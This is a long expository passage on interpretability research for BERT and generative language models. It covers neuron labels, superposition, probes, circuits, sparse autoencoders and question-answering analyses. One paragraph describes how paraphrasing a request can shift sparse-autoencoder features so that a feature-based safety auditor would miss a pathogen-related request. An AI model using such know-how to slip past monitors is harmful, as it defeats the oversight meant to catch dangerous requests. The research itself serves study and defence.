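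Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared RoBERTa-large, with 355 million parameters, with Vicuna, a generative model with 13 billion. They found that model size had no clear effect on plausibility or faithfulness, and that the dataset and scoring method mattered much more. More fine-tuning data usually made explanations more plausible but not more faithful.

This evidence is limited. The first study used only one scoring method, and the second compared an encoder with a decoder, so the difference in design could have hidden an effect of size. In Neely and colleagues' comparison, DistilBERT is larger than the BiLSTM and also mixes the words again in every layer, so either difference could explain why the scoring methods agree so much less on DistilBERT.

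## Reading neurons, directions and circuits

A list with one score per word has no entry for a combination such as "not good". The SQuAD regression had named features for pairs of words, but BERT combines words into its own unnamed features inside its layers. If researchers could find and name these features, they could explain an output in two steps, by showing which words produced a feature and how much that feature added to the score.

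Single neurons are the obvious place to look, but researchers use "neuron" in two ways. Some mean each of the 768 numbers in a BERT-base hidden state. Others mean each of the 3,072 numbers inside a feed-forward network that act a bit like switches. BERT-base has 36,864 of these across its 12 layers.

### Neuron 221

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT-base, without fine-tuning, on 624,712 sentences from four collections. For each sentence, they kept the classification token's final hidden state, a vector of 768 numbers. Then they picked one of the numbers and read the ten sentences for which it was highest.

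Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 was most active on those asking what a song means, such as one by Eric Clapton or Johnny Cash, so it looked like a detector of song titles. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the same neuron was most active on sentences that begin with a date. In novels, the top sentences had characters taking things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who checked only one collection would have found a convincing label that failed on the others.

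Neuron 221 was not unusual. Pairs of annotators judged whether sets of ten sentences had something in common, without knowing how the researchers had picked them. Both annotators found a pattern 80% of the time for a neuron's top sentences, compared with 14% for sentences drawn at random. But they also found one 82% of the time for the top sentences of a random direction, which is a randomly weighted sum of all 768 numbers. Individual neurons were apparently no more meaningful than random directions.

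Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's vector space. Each collection's sentences occupy their own region, so the sentences with the highest activations come from a different part of the space in each collection. Sentences with similar content also lie close together, so the ten farthest along any direction within a region tend to share a topic. Annotators may also have seen patterns that weren't there, since one found patterns in 56% of cases while another found an average of 1.6 patterns per case.

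The numbers still have some meaning. The researchers sorted each collection's sentences into five groups, from the lowest to the highest value of a neuron, and counted the words in each group. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, although this is still far more than chance would produce in all four. Most of the directions they found were therefore real within one kind of text but unreliable outside it. A company that labels neurons by reading its own complaint letters should expect the labels to hold only for complaint letters.

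*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion may not apply to neurons in generative models that raise the probability of one particular next word, because they are likely to do this in any context. The paper acknowledges that even such a neuron could respond only in certain kinds of text.

### Five features in two numbers

A neuron may also respond to unrelated things because the model has more features to store than neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this with very small networks. When the networks had to store five features in two numbers, and each feature was rarely present, they could represent more than two of them, an effect called superposition.

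Suppose a model stores five topics as five directions in a plane, spaced evenly around a circle:

| Topic | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Songs | 1 | 0 |
| Dates | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Football | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Chemistry | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Weather | 0.31 | −0.95 |

A text about songs gets the vector (1, 0). A later layer can recover the topic by taking the dot product of this vector with each topic's direction, which gives 1 for songs, 0.31 for dates and weather, and −0.81 for football and chemistry. If it then subtracts 0.31 from each result and sets anything negative to zero, only songs remain. The same method works for each of the other topics when it appears alone. But a person who examined either number in the vector as a neuron would find no single meaning. The first number, for example, is positive for songs, dates and weather.

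The scheme fails when topics occur together. A text about both songs and football gets the sum of their vectors, (0.19, 0.59), which points exactly in the dates direction. After the subtraction, dates is the only topic left. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that such collisions matter little if few features are present at once, so rare features are well suited to sharing space.

*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result that neurons can end up responding to several features even when there are more neurons than features. This can happen when the random starting values link several features to the same neuron and training does not separate them.

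### How much of BERT can one remove?

Other experiments suggest that BERT has redundant parts. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and switched off attention heads. Most heads made little difference when switched off alone. Cutting any one layer from 12 heads to its best head caused no statistically significant drop in accuracy, and the largest drop was just under one percentage point.

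Heads were then removed across all the layers, starting with those to which the loss was least sensitive. Accuracy changed little until about 40% of the 144 heads were gone, then fell sharply. So one can remove 11 of the 12 heads from any single layer, but not from every layer at once. Heads apparently overlap, like the feature groups in the SQuAD regression, so a head that seems useless when removed alone may be one of several that do the same job.

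BERT-base's hidden states contain 9,984 numbers for each token, 768 at the input and 768 in each of 12 layers. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) grouped numbers that rise and fall together, kept one from each group, and trained simple classifiers on what was left. They could discard 85% of the numbers without lowering average accuracy across 11 tasks. They needed far fewer for a single task, where 10 numbers retained at least 97% of the performance on detecting duplicate questions (QQP) and 290 did so for identifying parts of speech.

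This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it sounds, because Dalvi and colleagues discarded numbers after BERT had computed them, and the running model still used all 9,984. For QQP, fine-tuning had already trained BERT to gather the information for its prediction in the classification token, so needing only ten numbers to read the prediction is not so surprising. Their part-of-speech results come closer to simplifying the model itself. The input vectors and first two layers, which contain 37 million of the 110 million parameters, were enough for 93.9% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the whole model.

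BERT's parameter count is a poor measure of how much there is to explain. Some of its parts duplicate what others do, which leaves fewer distinct functions to describe, but it may also represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

The count is also the same for models that work differently. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the models had to recognize that the first sentence does not imply the second.

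Comparing neurons across separate pretraining runs is even harder because their numbering is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a feed-forward network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the output, so there is no reason to expect neuron 221 in one model to correspond to neuron 221 in another.

### Probes and random tags

Information that no single neuron carries may still be available from many of them together. A probe is a small classifier that tries to recover it. The simplest kind is linear:

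probabilities of the tags = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is a token's hidden state, and the probe learns the weights A and b from labeled examples while the language model stays fixed. For instance, to find out whether BERT represents parts of speech, researchers train a probe to predict from a token's hidden state whether it is a noun, a verb or another part of speech, then test the probe on new sentences.

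High accuracy is ambiguous, since the probe may have learned the task by itself. If a hidden state reveals which word it belongs to, the probe can memorize that "dog" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by inventing a task that only memorization can solve. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurs, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Selectivity is the difference:

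selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random tags

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good in the first column, but the large non-linear one can learn almost anything. The choice of measure also changes which layer seems to represent parts of speech better. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer is slightly more accurate than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second is more selective (31.4 against 26.0), probably because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

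*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, still presents selectivity as the check on probes and takes a high value to mean that the hidden states encode the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives reasons to doubt this. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task its random tag never changes. The control task is therefore not much like language, and the best model for it just memorizes each word's tag. A probe could have high selectivity partly because the comparison is so artificial.

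A more basic objection from the same work is that BERT cannot add information about a sentence by processing it, so anything a probe finds in a hidden state was already in the text. The layers can change how easy that information is to extract, but how easy it is also depends on the probe.

### Does BERT follow the classical pipeline?

Older language-processing systems labeled parts of speech, parsed the sentence, worked out who did what to whom, and then linked mentions of the same person or thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that BERT's layers follow roughly this order. If so, researchers would at least know what kind of feature to look for in each layer.

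They trained probes on the 24 layers of BERT-large for eight tasks and located each task in two ways. In one, the probe received a weighted average of all the layers and learned the weights s itself, which gives a center of gravity:

center of gravity = Σ ℓ × s_ℓ, summed over the layers ℓ

In the other, they added one layer at a time and recorded the gain in F1, Δ_ℓ, from each:

expected layer = Σ (ℓ × Δ_ℓ) / Σ Δ_ℓ

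If layer 1 adds 10 points, layer 2 adds 5 and layer 10 adds 5, the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 5 + 10 × 5) / 20 = 3.5. Parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical links, semantic roles and coreference.

Individual sentences often departed from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first classified Toronto as a city. They switched to an organization, the sports team, only after they had classified Toronto as the thing that got smoked. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar average order in a Dutch model and a multilingual one, and found that the information for each task was spread over several layers.

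Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, statistically tested the claim that BERT's layers follow the order of the classical NLP pipeline. The results were inconclusive because the two measures disagree. The expected layer has a correlation of 0.93 with the pipeline's order, but the center of gravity has a correlation of only 0.32, which could easily be chance.

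Another objection is that averaging layer numbers can hide how widely a task's gains are spread. A task that gains equally from all 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5, although nothing special happens in the middle. This matters because the most semantic tasks have the most spread-out gains. How evenly a task's gains are spread follows the pipeline order almost as closely as the expected layer does (an absolute correlation of 0.87). For six of the eight tasks, the largest single gain comes from the first layer. These results would also fit a model that works on grammar and meaning in parallel throughout, with the work on meaning spread more evenly across layers.

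Niu and colleagues then built a probe that weights both layers and tokens, separately for each sentence. On ten tasks, it used lower layers for surface properties such as sentence length, but it could not separate grammar from meaning. The rank correlation with the pipeline order was 0.50 for all ten tasks and 0.13 without the surface ones. Results also varied with the probe's random seed. The probe uses attention weights to locate information, so it is open to Jain and Wallace's objections and does not settle where BERT handles meaning. But the burden of proof is on those who claim a pipeline, and the evidence for its later stages is weak.

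### Present or used

Even a perfect probe would not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds, as Tenney and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the final hidden state of a complaint detector has two numbers, a for anger and t for past tense, and the score is 2a + 0·t. A probe can read the tense from t without error, even though changing t never changes the score.

To find out whether a model uses some information, one has to remove it and see what changes. Rogers and colleagues describe a 2020 method called amnesic probing, which takes the information a probe has found, removes it from the hidden states, and then lets the model continue. Removing part-of-speech information made BERT worse at predicting hidden words, so BERT uses that information for this task. They also report a study in which extra training on parsing made little difference to later tasks. This may mean those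 tasks need little grammar beyond what BERT already has.

### Undoing superposition

Probes can find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for features without labels. It is a small network that researchers train on a model's hidden states to rewrite each one as a combination of a few features from a long list:

f = φ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The function φ sets small or negative values to zero, and f has more numbers than h, often several times as many. Training keeps ĥ close to h and penalizes or limits the number of active features. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the model's vector space, just as each of the five topics is a direction in the plane.

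For that example, an ideal autoencoder would have the five directions as the rows of W₁ and −0.31 as each bias. It would turn (1, 0) into 0.69 for songs and zero for the other four, and W₂ would scale the result back to (1, 0). Given the text about songs and football, however, it would activate the unit for dates.

Software usually names each feature by summarizing the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi and colleagues used much the same procedure on neuron 221, so a feature's label may depend just as much on which texts someone happened to inspect.

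A transcoder has the same form as the autoencoder, but it takes a feed-forward network's input and is trained to predict that network's output. It therefore approximates a step of the calculation, whereas the autoencoder describes only a result.

### Patching one part at a time

Activation patching tests which parts of a model affect a behavior. It needs two similar texts with different answers, such as "The parents ___" and "The parent ___". The behavior can be measured as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", which might be 3 for the first text and −2 for the second. The researcher runs the model on both texts and saves every attention head's output. Then she runs it on the first text again, but replaces one head's output with the one saved from the second text. If the difference falls from 3 to 1, that head carries part of the information about whether the subject is singular or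 plural.

Testing every head and feed-forward network in BERT-base this way takes 156 extra runs for each pair of texts. Testing neurons one at a time takes many thousands, so researchers usually estimate the effects. They multiply the change in each neuron's value by a gradient, which they either average over a path, as in Integrated Gradients, or compute with the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation.

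The parts with the largest effects form a circuit. To check it, researchers replace all the other parts with their average values over many texts and measure how much of the behavior remains:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − nothing intact) / (full model − nothing intact)

If the full model gives a difference of 3, the circuit alone gives 2.5, and a model with every part averaged gives 0.5, faithfulness is (2.5 − 0.5) / (3 − 0.5) = 0.8. A second check is to remove only the circuit. If that leaves a difference of 1, then (1 − 0.5) / (3 − 0.5) = 0.2 of the behavior survives, presumably through parts left out of the circuit.

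### 200 neurons for a verb

By these standards, some circuits are very small. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1, a generative model with 8 billion parameters, makes a verb agree with its subject in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. About 200 feed-forward neurons were enough for almost perfect results on both checks. Reaching the same results with features from sparse autoencoders took just as many features. Many researchers had thought such features were necessary because neurons were too muddled to interpret.

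Circuits had to be about 100 times larger when they treated the outputs of the feed-forward networks as neurons instead of the switches inside them. They suggest that the switches are natural units because a non-linear function acts on each one separately, while a feature in the output need not line up with any single number. This may also explain why Bolukbasi and colleagues, who examined hidden states, found that random directions looked as meaningful as neurons.

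A small circuit is useful as an explanation if it stays the same from one text to the next and is specific to the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both properties on five generative models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, logic and school science questions. They took the top 10% of a model's parts for each example as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits.

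When the circuits were made of whole attention heads and feed-forward networks, they were consistent across examples but not specific to the task. A task's circuit typically covered 89% of the circuit for a single example, but removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. (With relevance propagation instead of Integrated Gradients, the figures were 78% and 5.4 points.) When the circuits were made of single neurons, removing a task's own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's, but the shared neurons typically covered only about 4% of an example's circuit.

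The neuron result seems to conflict with the neat circuit for verb agreement. The agreement sentences follow a few fixed templates, which probably helps the same neurons recur. Li and Subramani also found that reuse varied between tasks.

A bigger worry is that the choice of method affected the circuit more than the task did. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Circuits that Integrated Gradients found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The two versions of SHAP similarly disagreed about words in DistilBERT.

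### Swapping in a synonym

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) argue that a small paraphrase can change which sparse autoencoder or transcoder features are strongest for a sentence. In one example, the strongest features concern growing a pathogen before the paraphrase and workplace culture after it. A safety auditor who relied on these features would let the paraphrased request through.

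They replaced one word with a synonym in texts given to five generative models and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. On average across layers, roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 stayed the same, depending on the model. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, roughly 5 to 14 stayed the same.

Testing paraphrases can show that features change, but it can't rule out a worse paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff therefore also computed guaranteed bounds on the autoencoder's error. They drew a region around a sentence's hidden state that contained the hidden states of its paraphrases, and calculated how far the autoencoder's output could be from the true vector anywhere in that region. For GPT-2, the possible error grew so large in later layers that they doubt the features still mean much there. Retraining one autoencoder to reduce this bound cut it by about 90%. Even then,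 they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 strongest features.

The bounds may be too pessimistic, since such a region also contains vectors that no sentence would produce. They are also not guarantees for the whole model, because that calculation is too demanding. Ladner and Althoff instead drew a new region at each layer. Some of the change is in the model itself. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym replacements, and a faithful description should change when the prediction does.

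### What this means for encoders

All these 2026 experiments used models that generate text from left to right. Work on BERT in this area is mostly older and consists largely of probes and removal tests. The influence patterns of Lu and colleagues are perhaps the closest thing to a circuit for BERT.

Circuit methods should transfer to encoders in principle, because encoders have the same kinds of parts as generative models. BERT-base is small enough to patch every head exactly. But circuit research usually treats each part's output as an addition to a running total, which suits ModernBERT's normalization better than BERT's. In both models, information can flow from later words to earlier ones, so a circuit may include more routes than in a generative model.

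### Models built to be readable

Another option is to train a model so that its parts are readable from the start. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) did this in *Sparse Transformer* with a small five-layer generative model trained on simple children's stories. Each feed-forward network has 8,192 neurons, but for each token only the eight most active keep their values, and the rest become zero.

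In a test of readability, a language model described each of 100 neurons based on the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new texts. Random guessing gives a score of 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Readability score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Ordinary, equally good at predicting words | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, equally wide | 8,192 | 0.667 |

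The sparse model predicts "eat" with probability 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". A circuit of 11 neurons reproduces 95% of that probability. One of these neurons responds to a character's hunger, and forcing it to a strongly negative value makes "eat" much less likely and words like "spin" more likely. Across 15 other prompts, a typical circuit has 12 neurons.

The readable model needs eight times as many feed-forward neurons, and therefore parameters, as the ordinary model that predicts equally well. This is strong evidence that the difficulty does not come from the number of parameters. Width alone did little for readability, as the last row of the table shows. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a narrower, ordinary network to imitate one of the sparse ones, each of its neurons combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. The sparse network's extra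 parameters had allowed it to keep those roles separate.

The sparse model can also be used to test feature-finding methods because, unusually, its true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues measured how closely each neuron's output direction matched the nearest feature a method found, with 1 for a perfect match. Transcoders averaged 0.71 and sparse autoencoders 0.47. Autoencoders recovered features this imperfectly from a toy model with eight active neurons, so there is little reason to trust every feature they report in a large model.

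Nobody yet knows whether such a model would work at full size. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs took a different approach and built Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Like BERT, it learns by filling in masked words, although it hides anywhere from none to all of them. Just before the output, it rewrites each hidden state as a sum of concepts from a library of more than 33,000 that people can understand, plus a remainder. The score of an output word is then

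logit = Σ (strength of concept k × weight of concept k for that word) + remainder

This has the same form as the score in the SQuAD regression. Guide Labs reports that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The part that handles concepts has 4% of the parameters. In smaller versions, the performance loss did not grow with scale, and readability improved by the company's own measures.

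However, the readable sum comes late in the calculation. Ordinary Transformer layers first compute how strongly each concept is present, so someone who learns that "dissatisfaction" added 1.4 to a score still doesn't know which words made the model detect dissatisfaction.

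## Question answering: finding the answer in a passage

BERT processes a question and a passage as a single text. For "What causes precipitation to fall?", the input is the classification token, the question, a separator, the passage about precipitation and another separator. Every layer mixes information from all of these tokens, so question words can change the vectors of passage words and vice versa.

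### 1,536 new numbers

To turn BERT into a question answerer, Devlin and colleagues added only a start vector S and an end vector E. Each is as long as a hidden state, so in BERT-base they have 1,536 numbers between them. If Tᵢ is the final hidden state of passage token i, the probability that the answer starts there is

P(start at i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ), summed over all passage tokens j

The formula for the end is the same, with E in place of S. The score of a span that runs from token i to token j is

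score = S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, where j is not before i

The model outputs the span with the highest score. Fine-tuning raises the probabilities of the correct start and end by adjusting S, E and all of BERT's other parameters. With invented numbers, three tokens of the passage might score as follows:

| Token | Start score | End score |
|---|---|---|
| "under" | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| "gravity" | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| "drizzle" | 3.0 | 3.5 |

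"Gravity" wins with 11.0, ahead of "under gravity" with 10.0 and "drizzle" with 6.5.

For a one-token answer, the score simplifies to (S + E)·T. This is a weighted sum, like the score in the SQuAD regression, but its 768 inputs have no individual labels. It has no equivalent of the regression feature that pairs "cause" in the question with "under" in the passage, because it uses only the hidden states of passage tokens. The question can affect the score only through the earlier layers, which compute those hidden states.

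On SQuAD's development set, BERT-base reached an F1 of 88.5 and a single BERT-large reached 90.9. Seven BERT-large models combined scored 93.2 on the test set, after Devlin and colleagues first fine-tuned them on TriviaQA, another collection of questions. Explaining one of the combined system's answers would require explaining all seven models. A single BERT-large with the same extra training scored 91.8 on the test set, slightly above the 91.2 that Devlin and colleagues list for people. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the passage does not answer, and the model can respond to these by selecting the classification token. BERT-large scored 83.1 on SQuAD 2.0, and people scored 89.5.

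### How BERT found "detention"

In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019) followed the passage's vectors through every layer to see what happens to them before the final sum. They used models fine-tuned on three datasets: SQuAD; HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several parts of a text; and bAbI, a set of 20 artificial reasoning tasks with a vocabulary of only 230 words.

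For a sample of questions, they plotted each token's hidden-state vector as a point on a plane using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors differ most. They also ran a clustering algorithm on the full vectors, and its groups matched those in the plots.

One SQuAD question asks, "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?" In the passage, detention is "one of the most common punishments" at schools in several countries, including these two. Van Aken and colleagues describe four phases:

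1. In the early layers, words cluster by topic. School words form one group and countries another.
2. In the middle layers, words cluster by how this passage relates them. "Detention" and "schools" join the countries that use the punishment.
3. Later, the words of the question move close to the words of the sentence that contains the answer.
4. In the last layer, "detention" stands apart from all the other tokens.

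The bAbI example went through similar phases. To work out that Emily is afraid of cats, the model has to combine "Emily is a wolf" with "Wolves are afraid of cats". "Emily" and "wolf" were in the same cluster in the middle layers, and "cats" was separate from the other words at the end.

Probes at each layer gave a similar order. Information about the types of names became available first, while probes for links between mentions and for relations between entities peaked in later layers. The probe for picking out the sentences relevant to the question did best in the last layers. This probe never did well on HotpotQA, which fits the model's drop in F1 from 80.4 when the text contained only relevant sentences to 56.8 when it also contained distracting ones.

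Fine-tuning hardly changed how well the probes recognized names, mentions and relations in BERT-base, so pretraining had apparently provided most of that information. Fine-tuning improved their recognition of the question type from layer 5 onward in the SQuAD model but worsened it in the bAbI model, probably because bAbI's answers follow such regular sentence patterns that the question type adds little.

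Wrong answers followed two patterns. When the model was fairly confident, the phases looked normal but centered on the wrong answer. In one case, early layers placed the question near the wrong sentence, and the model answered "lectures", a word from that sentence. When the model's confidence was low, most tokens stayed in one large cluster, and sometimes the topical clusters of the first phase lasted into late layers. Someone inspecting the pictures might therefore see where a mistake began.

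However, the pictures do not show what caused an answer. The fourth phase follows almost directly from the output formula, since BERT can select a token only if its vector has unusually large products with S and E. In the third phase, the question and the right sentence share words like "common" and "punishment", and similar words tend to have similar vectors anyway, so their closeness may not mean that BERT matched the two. The probes were small non-linear networks, so they may have done some of the matching, and BERT does not necessarily use the information they found.

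### Cutting the passage off from the question

One way to test for cause is to block part of the calculation. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Multilingual Multi-Aspect Explainability Analyses on Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, removed attention between the question and the passage, or within either one, in all layers of BERT-base. They also fine-tuned new models with the same attention blocked from the start. The table shows the percentage of SQuAD answers that exactly matched the correct answer.

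| Attention removed | Blocked after fine-tuning | Blocked during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| Question tokens to the passage | 77.5 | 79.9 |
| Question tokens to each other | 40.5 | 76.4 |
| Passage tokens to each other | 6.9 | 34.4 |
| Passage tokens to the question | 4.4 | 12.8 |

Almost all the influence that matters runs from the question to the passage. Cui and colleagues attribute this to length, since a passage has many more tokens than a question, so the last kind of blocking affects more of the averages. A simpler explanation is that BERT reads the answer from the passage tokens' vectors. If no information from the question reaches those vectors, BERT will give much the same answer to any two questions about a passage. The pictures could not have shown this asymmetry, because the distance between two groups of points is the same in both directions.

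The second column also shows that blocking attention can hurt a model that relies on it even when the task hardly requires it. Blocking attention among question tokens halved the original model's accuracy, but a model trained without that attention lost only four points.

### When can BERT do without a word?

Blocking attention shows what the model needs in general, but not which words it needs for a particular answer. One way to look for those words is to delete as many as possible without changing the answer, but the result can be very misleading. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about where the Broncos practiced for the Super Bowl. The passage gives a practice site and a hotel for each team: Stanford University and the Santa Clara Marriott for the Broncos, San Jose State and the San Jose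 Marriott for the Panthers. The smallest input that preserves the answer is essentially "Stanford University", without the question. A model given only one possible answer will choose it, so this doesn't show that the model ignored everything else when it had the whole text.

De Cao and colleagues call this hindsight bias, because the search for the smallest input already has the final answer. Their method, differentiable masking, tries to avoid it by deciding what to remove from only part of the calculation. A small classifier receives the hidden states up to some layer and outputs a zᵢ for each input token, which is 1 to keep the token and 0 to remove it. The model then runs again from the beginning on the altered vectors

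x̂ᵢ = zᵢxᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)b

where xᵢ is the token's input vector and b is a learned vector that replaces removed tokens. Training makes the classifiers remove as many tokens as they can while keeping the model's new output within a set distance of the original. A step from 1 to 0 has no useful derivative, so during training the method draws each zᵢ at random from a distribution that allows values in between. The classifiers learn from a whole dataset, so they cannot search for a lucky deletion in each text.

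A small network that decides whether a list contains more 8s than 1s illustrates the difference. Searching for the smallest input that gives the same answer leaves a single 8, although the network must have counted both digits. Differentiable masking removes nothing when it has only the input vectors. One layer later, when the network has combined the digits with the question, the method removes everything except the 8s and 1s.

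On SQuAD, De Cao and colleagues applied the method to a 24-layer BERT-large model. The method could usually remove conjunctions right away and prepositions after the first layer, presumably because BERT had learned to fill in such words during pretraining. It usually had to keep proper nouns until after layer 14. It could remove "Santa Clara Marriott" only after 13 to 16 layers, so the model apparently needed that many layers to rule it out as an answer. The method generally had to keep question words longer than passage words. Punctuation was among the last things it could remove, perhaps because punctuation separates sentences.

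Even when the method removed over 95% of the tokens, the model nearly always gave the same answer as before. When that answer was wrong, the method still kept the tokens of the right answer about 60% of the time, which suggests the right answer was often still a serious candidate.

This is probably the best available account of when BERT needs particular words, but each classifier is also a kind of probe. It may have learned for itself that "and" rarely matters in SQuAD. When it removes "Santa Clara Marriott" after layer 16, this shows that the hidden states contain enough information to rule the hotel out, not that BERT used this information at that point. The altered inputs are also very unlike normal text, and b was trained specifically to preserve the answers.

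### Jeff Dean in the Champ Bowl

Another way to find out what influences an answer is to add text that shouldn't affect it. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested a model on a question that asks which quarterback was 38 years old when he played in Super Bowl XXXIII. The model correctly answered John Elway, who is named in the passage. When they added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the passage, the model changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

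To make such sentences, their program replaces names, numbers and other words in the question with similar or opposite ones, invents an answer of the right type and combines the two into a statement. People then correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the real answer. One test adds one of the remaining sentences, chosen at random. A harder test tries up to five on the model and keeps the one that makes its answer worst.

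They tested 16 models, all older than BERT, and the harder test lowered the models' average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4. Later papers ran the tests on BERT. Yeh and Chen (2019) used BERT-base in *QAInfomax*, and *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (2020) reports lower scores for another BERT model.

| | Original passage | Random added sentence | Worst added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
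| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| SQuAD logistic regression | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |
| BERT-base, Yeh and Chen | 88.5 | 63.4 | 51.0 |
| BERT, *Sub-part Alignment* | 87.8 | 52.6 | 39.2 |

Yeh and Chen report the best of at least three runs, which may explain some of the gap between the two BERT results. Human performance drops partly because the test involves five attempts at a question, which leaves more room for careless mistakes.

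The logistic regression lost more than half its score, so readable weights don't protect a model against distracting sentences. They would make the failure easier to diagnose, because anyone could look up which features gave "Jeff Dean" its score. Diagnosing the failure in BERT would require attribution scores, and nobody could have predicted it from even perfect scores for the original passage, because those cover only the words in that passage.

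BERT-style models probably rely on words that the question shares with the passage. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, fine-tuned a separate BERT-base model on each of five datasets. The more words a question shared with its passage, the more of these models answered it correctly. When the passage did not contain the answer, more shared words led more models to wrongly give one anyway. Shuffling the sentences of each passage lowered F1 on SQuAD 2.0 only from 75.6 to 70.5, so most answers did not depend on how the passage was organized.

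### From "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did"

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) shortened questions by repeatedly removing a word with a low importance score, as long as the model's answer stayed exactly the same. They cut "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model still answered "Colorado Springs experiments", while its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, about two words of a SQuAD question were left. People's F1 score fell from 80.6 on the full questions to 31.7 on the shortened ones.

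The model was DrQA, an older system without BERT's pretraining, but BERT did no better. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, cut SQuAD questions for BERT-base from an average of 11.5 tokens to 2.3. In 85% of cases, BERT was more confident with the shortened question than with the full one.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since models are not trained to be uncertain about nonsense. When they trained DrQA to be uncertain about shortened questions, the average length of the shortened questions that preserved its answers rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy. Longpre and colleagues doubt that overconfidence is the whole explanation, because pretrained models tend to have better-calibrated confidence, yet their shortened questions were not any longer. The remaining words are also not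 random or specific to one dataset. The words kept by BERT models from different training runs overlapped by 57%, compared with 14% for random deletion. Models trained on one dataset also did much better with another dataset's shortened questions than with randomly shortened ones. When Longpre and colleagues trained models to be uncertain about shortened questions, F1 on other datasets fell by an average of 2.7 points. They suggest that the remaining words may carry useful signals that people cannot interpret.

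But the most common shortened question for SQuAD, at 40%, was an empty one, so in those cases the passage alone must have been enough to produce the same answer. That share is surprisingly large, given that Cui and colleagues' retrained model got only 12.8% of answers exactly right when the passage could not draw on the question. Sen and Saffari's model scored 49.5 on SQuAD 2.0 with no question, but mainly because it did better on unanswerable questions. With only the first word of each question, it scored 22.8.

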